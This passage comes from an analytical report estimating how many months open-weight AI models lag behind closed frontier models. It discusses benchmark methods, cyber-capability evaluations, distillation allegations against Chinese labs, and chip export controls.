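Google's evidence is weaker still. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some of the work. In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports his remark and the lab's finding that about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. His remark and the October report can both be true if AI now does much of the work but overall progress has not sped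 up. The remark is weaker evidence about a speed-up than the report because it came without a measurement.

OpenAI's data are harder to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, found that the company's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. 机器之心 notes that the company's capability scores did not accelerate as much.

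### Does know-how last longer than chips?

Kaplan's article complicates Ho's argument based on computing power. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had produced most of the recent gains in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations for one training run. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, often much less. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of 10²⁶ operations, a large difference but one that a well-funded follower could hope to close.

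backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, drew the worrying conclusion that governments may be unable to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large amounts of computing. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic was speaking of "most" models. Its largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final run. His figures therefore weaken the idea that followers can't afford to train a frontier model, but not Ho's point that they can't afford as many experiments. Davidson (2026) adds in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods work better at larger scale. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design saves almost nothing in a small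 training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A leaked method like this would be worth more to a developer with more chips.

A lead in any single piece of know-how probably disappears sooner than a lead in chips, because employees change jobs and rivals learn from a product's existence that it can be built. Ho had heard that Anthropic reproduced the basic idea of o1 about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Anthropic evidently worries about leaks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some know-how is harder to carry away, such as the thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) that Anthropic runs. But a lead in know-how lasts mainly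 because the leader keeps developing new know-how to replace what has leaked, which requires chips.

### The reply from those who expect the lead to shrink

The tools that speed up research also spread to followers. If Anthropic's current model doubles the pace of research, an equally good open-weight model should help everyone else some months later, and followers can buy access to closed coding agents even sooner. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investor Sequoia Capital, adds that every Western advance gives Chinese developers another model to distill from, which makes the last and most expensive part of catching up cheaper.

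The reply is stronger when the lead is measured in months. Suppose again that the leader gains 24 points a year and the open-weight developers are 8 points, or four months, behind. AI tools then double the leader's pace, and the followers get the same benefit four months later. In those four months the leader gains 16 points and the followers gain 8, so the gap doubles to 16 points. But at the new pace of 48 points a year, 16 points is still a four-month lead.

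The lag grows only if the tools reach followers later than other capabilities do, or help followers less. If the tools took ten months to arrive, the lag would settle at seven months. If a chip shortage meant followers could run fewer copies and reached only 36 points a year, the lag would keep growing by three months every year. So AI-assisted research lengthens the leaders' lead only if they also have a lasting advantage in chips or keep models to themselves. The example also gives little reason to expect the lag to shrink, because followers who receive the same help later only keep pace.

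### What this view predicts

If the leaders keep their lead, the lag in months should stay roughly level or grow, even as individual open releases briefly shorten it. The gap in scores should widen when the frontier speeds up. Open-weight developers should come closest when one kind of model has been around for a while, and fall back when the leaders introduce a new kind. After a strong open release, the leaders' spending on computing should keep growing faster than the followers'.

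The website State of AI proposes a test for Chinese developers, which is to take first place on a major general ranking, such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis's index, and keep it through routine updates. An open-weight model that passed would be evidence against the view that leading developers keep their lead, although they might still be ahead with unreleased models. An open-weight developer being first with a new kind of model would be stronger evidence, because it could not have copied or distilled a model that did not yet exist.

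## How many months open-weight models are behind

In measurements made in 2026, the best open-weight models were three to ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests and the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Most of the detailed measurements predate Kimi K3, so there is less evidence about the newest models than about those from the spring.

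### A four-month average

Epoch AI's estimate of four months is an average of the daily lags from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time between that date and the day being measured.

The averaging matters because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. A figure from launch day, when interest is greatest, is therefore close to the lowest value in the cycle.

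ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI needed a rule for when a closed model was "significantly better" than an open-weight one. It used a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and refitting the index to each one. If the open-weight model beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these refits, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up. The rule is generous to open-weight models, since a model can lose in 19 refits out of 20 and still count as level. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

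The average capability gap in the same period was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months, which fits the strict rule better than the tolerant one.

For the period from January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points. The change from three months to four is too small to establish a trend. The first average covers almost three years, while the second covers only five months, about enough time for two or three important open releases. The size of a point also differs slightly between the two editions, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in. GPT-5 scores 150 in both, but OpenAI's o3 moved from about 144 to about 147.

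### Kimi K2.6 under the two rules

Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and the model scores 151.60 points in Epoch AI's May data. The earliest closed model with a higher score is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.45. For each closed model in the table, the last column shows K2.6's lag on its release day if that closed model is the latest record holder K2.6 matches.

| Closed model that set a new record | Released | ECI | K2.6's lag |
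|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 150.21 | 154 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.45 | 131 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.19 | 75 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 155.89 | 61 days |

Two other closed models, GPT-5.1 (November 13) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24), came out around the same time as Gemini 3 Pro. Both scored just under 150, which was not a record, so they don't affect the calculation.

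Under the strict rule, K2.6 beats GPT-5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro. November 17, 2025 was the last day when no closed model had a higher score than K2.6, which puts K2.6 154 days, or about five months, behind.

The tolerant rule almost certainly counts Gemini 3 Pro as matched. It is less than two points ahead of K2.6, and their uncertainty ranges mostly overlap (148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro). The overlap alone doesn't establish a match, because Epoch AI compares the models within each refit, where errors that affect both cancel out. But a lead that small probably wouldn't appear in more than 95 percent of refits. Counting Gemini 3 Pro as matched reduces the lag to 131 days. GPT-5.2 Pro is 0.74 points further ahead, and if K2.6 counts as matching that model too, the lag falls to 75 days.

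A difference of less than one point can therefore change the lag by almost two months. The lag also grows each day that no better open-weight model appears. If none had replaced K2.6 by May 28, its strict lag that day would have been 192 days.

### Public tests and private tests

Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Analysts tried to measure this difference using 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed some of the same ones on January 20, 2025, so the lag for each of those was 4.3 months.

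About 110 such measurements showed open-weight models lagging by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. In both sets, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and then grew. The sets share no benchmarks, so their agreement makes it more likely that the growth was real.

The estimated lags are less certain than the difference between them. Some benchmarks omit some models, and a missing open-weight model can make a lag look longer than it was. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which measurements were sound enough to keep, and the analysts sometimes overruled it, but only to keep more measurements. Developers reported some of the scores from 2023 and 2024 themselves. Some of the private tests were not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and this access may have raised closed models' scores and made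 the lag on private tests look too long. Still, the analysts suspect that the lag on real work is longer than on any benchmark, because developers train on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain.

A test of a single model found a similar difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's own set of tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

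CAISI combines the tests with a method from school examinations, item response theory. Each model i has a capability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model has an even chance of answering a question correctly when the question's difficulty equals the model's capability. CAISI fits the capability and difficulty values to all the results, then scales them so that an extra 200 points of capability roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a typical task were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

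The individual tests look very different from one another:

| Test | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
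| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

V4 Pro was close to the leaders on the three best-known tests and far behind on the other three, for which DeepSeek had not reported results. A plausible explanation is that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro to do well on familiar tests. But the hacking challenges are public too, so V4 Pro may instead be weaker at hacking than at mathematics.

The eight-month figure is open to several objections. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, but it used only one test each for hacking and abstract reasoning. As a result, the three tests on which V4 Pro did badly carry about half the weight of the nine it took. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the challenges. Someone who cares mainly about science and mathematics could fairly say that V4 Pro was much less than eight months behind. However, CAISI chose its tests before it saw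 the results, and it checked that it was running the model correctly by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA score.

Ten weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This six-month lag is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of eight months, because CAISI had changed the tests. It had dropped abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been weak, and added a second hacking benchmark. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and V4 Pro 44 percent. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the newer open-weight model showed no progress on that test. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

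### Hacking skills

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking skills since 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind, while GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven.

The shorter end of that range comes from 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Their difficulty runs from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of someone with at least ten years of experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. AISI matched V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 465*, read the same results less favorably and placed V4 Pro between Claude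 Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would mean a lag of five to eight and a half months.

The longer estimates come from tests on simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own. One network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

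AISI cautioned that GLM-5.2 had matched models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved on earlier models by some of the largest margins AISI had seen. Open-weight developers had not yet matched those gains.

Kimi K3 closed only part of the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models on two cyber tests. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never achieved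 the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into months. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at about 41 percent on ExploitBench, which suggests K3 had not caught up with a model almost three months older. The comparison is rough because GLM-5.2's score differed by two or three points between the reports.

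By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained it for security work and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on a version of the ECI limited to hacking tests.

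That looks like a longer lag than AISI's four to seven months, but the two were probably counted to different dates. AISI counted to the day each open-weight model came out. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October figure as a comparison with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", so they were counting back from October. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Counted to that day, the lag would be about four to five months, about the same as GLM-5.2's on the separate tasks. Hacking is therefore the area with the best evidence that the lag shrank after 2025, but the lag there does not seem to have kept shrinking during 2026.

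### Three eras and three windows

Cloutier and colleagues claim a much stronger trend. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and ask how long open-weight developers took to match the first important closed model of each era. They ran most of the benchmarks themselves, used different ones for each era, and set the best result in each to 100.

With each new era, open-weight models have taken about half as long to catch up. In the first era, the model to match was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 75.7 points and which OpenAI opened to developers in March 2023. Llama 2 scored 39.9, and Meta didn't pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, almost 17 months after the March opening. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's R1 came within 12.1 points of o1-preview, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months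 after o1-preview came out. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

Three windows give only two halvings, and both depend on which models the analysts paired. Cloutier and colleagues begin the third era with Opus 4.5 because most experts do. But GPT-5.2, from the same months, scored higher on their benchmarks, and an open-weight model took six months to pass it. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the window shrinks from eight and a half months to six, which is less than a halving.

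The estimate for the second window is even less robust. In Epoch AI's May data, the original R1 scores 139.9 points and o1-preview scores 136.0. By that index, DeepSeek took only 4.3 months to pass o1-preview, and catching up was no faster in the third era than in the second.

Matching the model that opened an era is also different from matching the frontier. By the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, OpenAI and Google had released several stronger models. Cloutier and colleagues have good evidence that open-weight developers now copy a new kind of model much sooner than they did in 2023. But they may not be closer to the leaders' current models, because the leaders also release models more often.

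### Kimi K3 and later models

Kimi K3 was the largest step toward the frontier since R1. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites, as judged by the testing firm Arena. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored above Fable 5 on their composite of agentic tests, though they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

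Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that Moonshot's K3 had cut the lag from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. He argued that DeepSeek came close with R1 in January 2025 because it turned to reasoning models faster than many American companies, whereas Moonshot did well at everything developers already knew mattered, including data, model design and training tasks. That approach may be easier to repeat than a quick change of direction.

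Lambert's range is a judgment based on launch materials and early rankings, which tend to favor new models. The joint British and American hacking tests, which came out a week after K3's launch, were less favorable to K3. Epoch AI's visual test from September also showed a longer lag. It questioned models on 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

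Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the shortest recent lag, at 93 days on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured the lag by finding when closed models first reached the same score. If he counted back from December 3, K3.1 Pro matched the best closed models of about September 1. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind by the same measure, so an American buyer who wanted open weights but not a Chinese model might face a lag almost twice as long.

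### One model with five different lags

GLM-5.2 is useful for comparing methods because many people tested it. Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026, and that date is the same for every estimate, so any disagreement about its lag must come from which tests were used and how the lag was counted.

| Who measured, and on what | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | At most 2 months |
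| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The developer's own estimate of the lag is the shortest. The lag is longest on long tasks that a model must complete alone, and public tests of single skills fall in between. Estimates can therefore differ by several months because of the kind of test alone, even if no one has made a mistake.

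The direction of counting can matter just as much, because looking back from an open model and looking forward from a closed one answer different questions. R1 scored 139.9 on the ECI, a level closed models first passed with o1 on December 17, 2024, 34 days before R1's release. Counting from o1-preview, the model R1 was meant to match, gives a lag of 130 days. Counting forward from o1 to the first open model to reach its score, Alibaba's Qwen3 update of July 2025, gives 220 days. DeepSeek's updated R1 had missed o1's score by less than a point in May.

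People usually want to know when open-weight models will match today's best closed model, but that wait can't be measured until it ends. If researchers average only the finished waits for recent closed models, they leave out the longest ones, and the lag seems to shrink. The 17-benchmark analysis avoids this by dating each lag to the open-weight model that ended it. The drawback is that a long delay left by earlier open-weight models can count against the model that ends it. For example, Kimi K2.5 ended a wait of around ten months on ARC-AGI-2, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier overall.

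Hosting is another source of error, and it makes open-weight models look worse. A closed model runs on its developer's service, but the same open weights can run on many hosts, some of which set them up badly. Researchers with private questions often avoid the developer's service so that the questions don't leak, which makes them rely more on outside hosts. Artificial Analysis (2026) now publishes an index of how an open-weight model's accuracy varies between hosts. Even when CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower until CAISI used Z.ai's recommended instructions. Some of the difference between public and private tests may therefore come from faulty setups rather than training to the test.

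These estimates all leave out the leaders' unreleased closed models. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of closed models for its capability tests so that refusals would not lower their scores. That is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but ordinary customers get the version with the safeguards on.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Until the spring of 2026, the lag rose and fell without much of a trend. Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The lag was short when DeepSeek's R1 came out and longer afterward. In November 2025, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. American developers were meanwhile releasing Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

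Extrapolating the lag from a single index can be misleading. In June, Dborin (2026) noted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been falling since the summer of 2024, and that a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, did not take this prediction seriously. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. On December 3, the lag by Raschka's measurement was still 93 days.

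The lag probably did shrink in the summer, though. K3 and K3.1 Pro came within three to five months on general tests, whereas the best open-weight models had averaged four to six months behind in Epoch AI's data for the first half of the year. Part of that difference arises because the K3 and K3.1 Pro figures are from launch day, while Epoch's is a daily average. If a new best open-weight model appears every three months, the average lag is about a month and a half longer than the lag on launch day. The remaining narrowing is perhaps a month, and R1 had come at least as close before the lag grew again.

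There is even less evidence that the lag is shrinking on private tests and long tasks. The only broad comparison of private benchmarks found a growing lag, though it predates K3, and the lag in results from September and October is still around six or seven months. Overall, the lag has probably stayed roughly steady since 2023, at about four to eight months depending on the test, with late 2026 near the low end of that range on public tests. A few more months of data could change this assessment, especially if K3.1 Pro or its successors did as well on private benchmarks as on public ones.

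The frontier advanced by about 6 ECI points a year before reasoning models and has advanced by 14 a year since, so open-weight developers had to more than double their own pace to stay the same number of months behind.

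## Whether published weights are what lets rivals catch up

Open-weight developers could build on each other's published models to keep pace with the leaders. They also had answers from closed models, rented American chips, leaked know-how and good engineers, all of which would have helped them even if nobody had published any weights. Published weights seem to matter a great deal to developers who could not train a large model themselves, and much less to the few companies that come closest to the frontier.

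### Who builds on open models

When DeepSeek released R1, it also published smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Without those companies' published weights, DeepSeek would have had to spend some time and money pretraining its own small models. R1 itself would have been just as good, because DeepSeek built it on its own base model, V3.

Open weights can determine whether a university project is possible. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters that they could hardly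 have pretrained on their own.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers, too, were building products on Chinese open models. Without those models, the developers would probably have paid for a closed one or started from a weaker American open one. The Chinese releases helped them compete for customers, but this reuse doesn't explain how Chinese models got so close to the frontier.

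Reuse of published weights near the frontier is harder to document. The best evidence is a claim, repeated by AI Proem, that many Chinese developers start from DeepSeek's open base model. If so, those developers would have taken longer to get close to DeepSeek without its weights, perhaps by months. But those weights don't explain how DeepSeek itself got close to OpenAI.

Reasoning models allow a rough comparison between catching up with a closed model and catching up with an open one. OpenAI published neither o1's weights nor its training method, and hid the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek still passed o1-preview's score on Epoch AI's index within 130 days. From January 20, 2025, every developer had R1's weights, a description of its training and its visible reasoning. Alibaba was the next company to publish an open model as good as o1, 186 days later. Alibaba had slightly further to go,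 because R1 scored a little below o1, and it might have needed even longer without R1. Still, this comparison shows no sign that publication made the second round of catching up faster than the first.

DeepSeek's description of its methods may also have helped strong rivals more than the weights did. A developer with its own good base model could read the paper and apply the same kind of reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek had published the paper but withheld the weights, that developer would have lost little beyond a useful model to distill from.

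### The accusations of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* sets out the allegations by company:

| Company | What the agencies allege | When |
|---|---|---|
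| DeepSeek | Organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT, for its Kimi models | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Copying reasoning and coding skills | Late 2025 and early 2026 |
| MiniMax | Extracting written reasoning and reinforcement learning data | No date given |
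| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, the companies opened fraudulent accounts and sent requests through resellers that strip out identifying information. When a provider blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another. They also asked models to narrate the reasoning behind their earlier answers, which can reveal reasoning the provider meant to hide.

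The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. If they are right, the companies learned mostly from closed models, and publishing weights has little to do with the small lag. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no commitments.

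The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million excludes data obtained through distillation. That data may have been cheap, however. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the roughly 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models would cost $40,000, and the 100 billion that MiniMax may have collected from Claude would cost $1 million. The much larger omission is the cost of creating the model being distilled. Its American developer has already paid that cost, and followers don't have to pay it again.

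Account numbers and token counts are evidence of how hard a company tried to copy a model, but they don't show how much worse its own model would have been otherwise. Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. Toner (2026) had those figures when she concluded in April, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, that public information did not show how much distillation had helped, and that it was unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

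Toner reasons that distillation replaces only part of the work. It supplies training data, but a developer still needs chips, a model design and a sequence of training steps. She thinks several other factors matter at least as much, including innovation by Chinese engineers. Know-how also leaks in ways unrelated to open weights. A researcher who changes jobs may remember a trade secret that fits in a single sentence. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages, and in January 2026 a court found a former Google employee guilty of taking confidential information, much of it about the company's AI chips. Toner doesn't trace any of these leaks to a particular Chinese model, so they show that rivals can gain know-how this way but give little indication of how much it has helped them catch up.

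By November, the disagreement over why the gap had narrowed still rested largely on assertions. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts may be biased, since Washington was tightening its controls on China at the time and people close to the developers have reasons to credit the engineers.

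### What a student model learns from a closed one

Researchers have measured the gain from distillation directly in small models by training the same model with and without a teacher's answers. *PassNet* (2026) tested how well models write code that makes neural networks run faster. The study trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on 3,899 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's better attempts at 4,476 problems. Qwen's score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, which closed about 86 percent of the gap to frontier models, which scored 0.410.

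That is a large gain from a few thousand examples, but on one narrow task that the examples closely matched. A test in *The Distillation Game* (2026) covers two difficulty levels and separates the value of a teacher's reasoning from the value of correct answers. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on problems with answers alone and then on reasoning from each of three closed models:

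| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Compared with training on answers alone, training on the reasoning as well helped enormously on the school problems but added between one and five points on the harder ones. One plausible explanation is that the small model could already do most of the arithmetic in the school problems and mainly learned to write out its steps. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text, so a closed developer that shows only summaries reduces how much rivals can learn from its model but does not prevent it.

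Neither result includes a comparison with an open teacher. If training on answers from R1 or Kimi K2.5 would have improved Llama almost as much, the closed models were convenient but unnecessary, and published weights would also help rivals catch up. The students were also far weaker than their teachers. A model only a few months behind its teacher has already learned most of what the teacher's ordinary answers contain, so these gains probably overstate what Moonshot or DeepSeek gets from the same number of examples.

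In both experiments and the Shanghai project, the researchers used a closed model as the teacher and an open-weight model as the student. Groups like these need both, while companies that pretrain their own models need only the teacher. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. When a company publishes the weights of a model trained this way, people who have never had an OpenAI account can build on some of what it gained from OpenAI's models.

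### A delay at Z.ai

The most informative evidence on models near the frontier since Toner's testimony is the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. Z.ai had planned to release it in November 2026 but had not done so by November 26. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, cites two people who knew of the plan, one of whom attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

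Z.ai could also have trained its models on the outputs of an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was published in July and which any company with enough chips could run without permission. If better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic still slowed Z.ai down, then open models were not a full substitute for closed ones. This makes sense because Z.ai's own models are among the best open ones, so it would gain little from training on similar models.

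The evidence is thin, though. One anonymous person named the safeguards as a partial cause, and a model four times the size of its predecessor might have been late anyway. Z.ai also kept improving its existing models. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which is built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai's own engineering made up for much of what it could no longer copy.

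Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, had predicted trouble of this kind in an April memo. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he wrote that companies that build on distillation have "fragile foundations" and should have little confidence in their models as American defenses improve. The September advisory goes further and suggests that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A provider that guesses wrong would give an ordinary paying customer worse answers. The measure would also make open-weight models more attractive to distill from, because nobody can tamper with a model that is already on the user's own servers.

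### Chips that followers rent

A rival can do little with open weights if it lacks chips. American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centers abroad. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required a license to supply them with large amounts of this computing power. The rule also adds license requirements for five countries where chips are likely to be diverted, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

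Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its recent releases have been about six months apart, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On that schedule, the next major model is due around January 2027.

Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model came just as close to the frontier. Suppose a developer is three months behind on launch day. If it releases every six months, its lag grows to nine months before the next launch and averages six. If it releases once a year, those figures rise to 15 and nine. Other developers may release something better in the meantime, but the Chinese ones face the same rule.

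Moonshot's expectation that losing access to American chips would double the time it needs also suggests that building on other companies' published weights is not the main way to keep pace. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all published strong models, which Moonshot could keep using with fewer chips. But the estimate comes from unnamed people and assumes a total loss of access, whereas the rule allows for licenses. Chinese chips could also replace some of the American ones, as they did for Meituan's trillion-parameter model.

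Rhodium Group estimated how tighter controls would change the computing gap, the ratio of all AI computing in the United States to all that is available to Chinese firms. Strictly enforcing the rule, cracking down on smuggling and ending exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China would together raise the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 if it grows fast. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the ratio would fall to 5 or 3 by 2030.

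The earlier calculation of a steady lag can turn these ratios into months and show where open weights come in. With effective computing again growing tenfold a year on both sides, the lag in years is

log(computing ratio ÷ help from copying) ÷ log(10)

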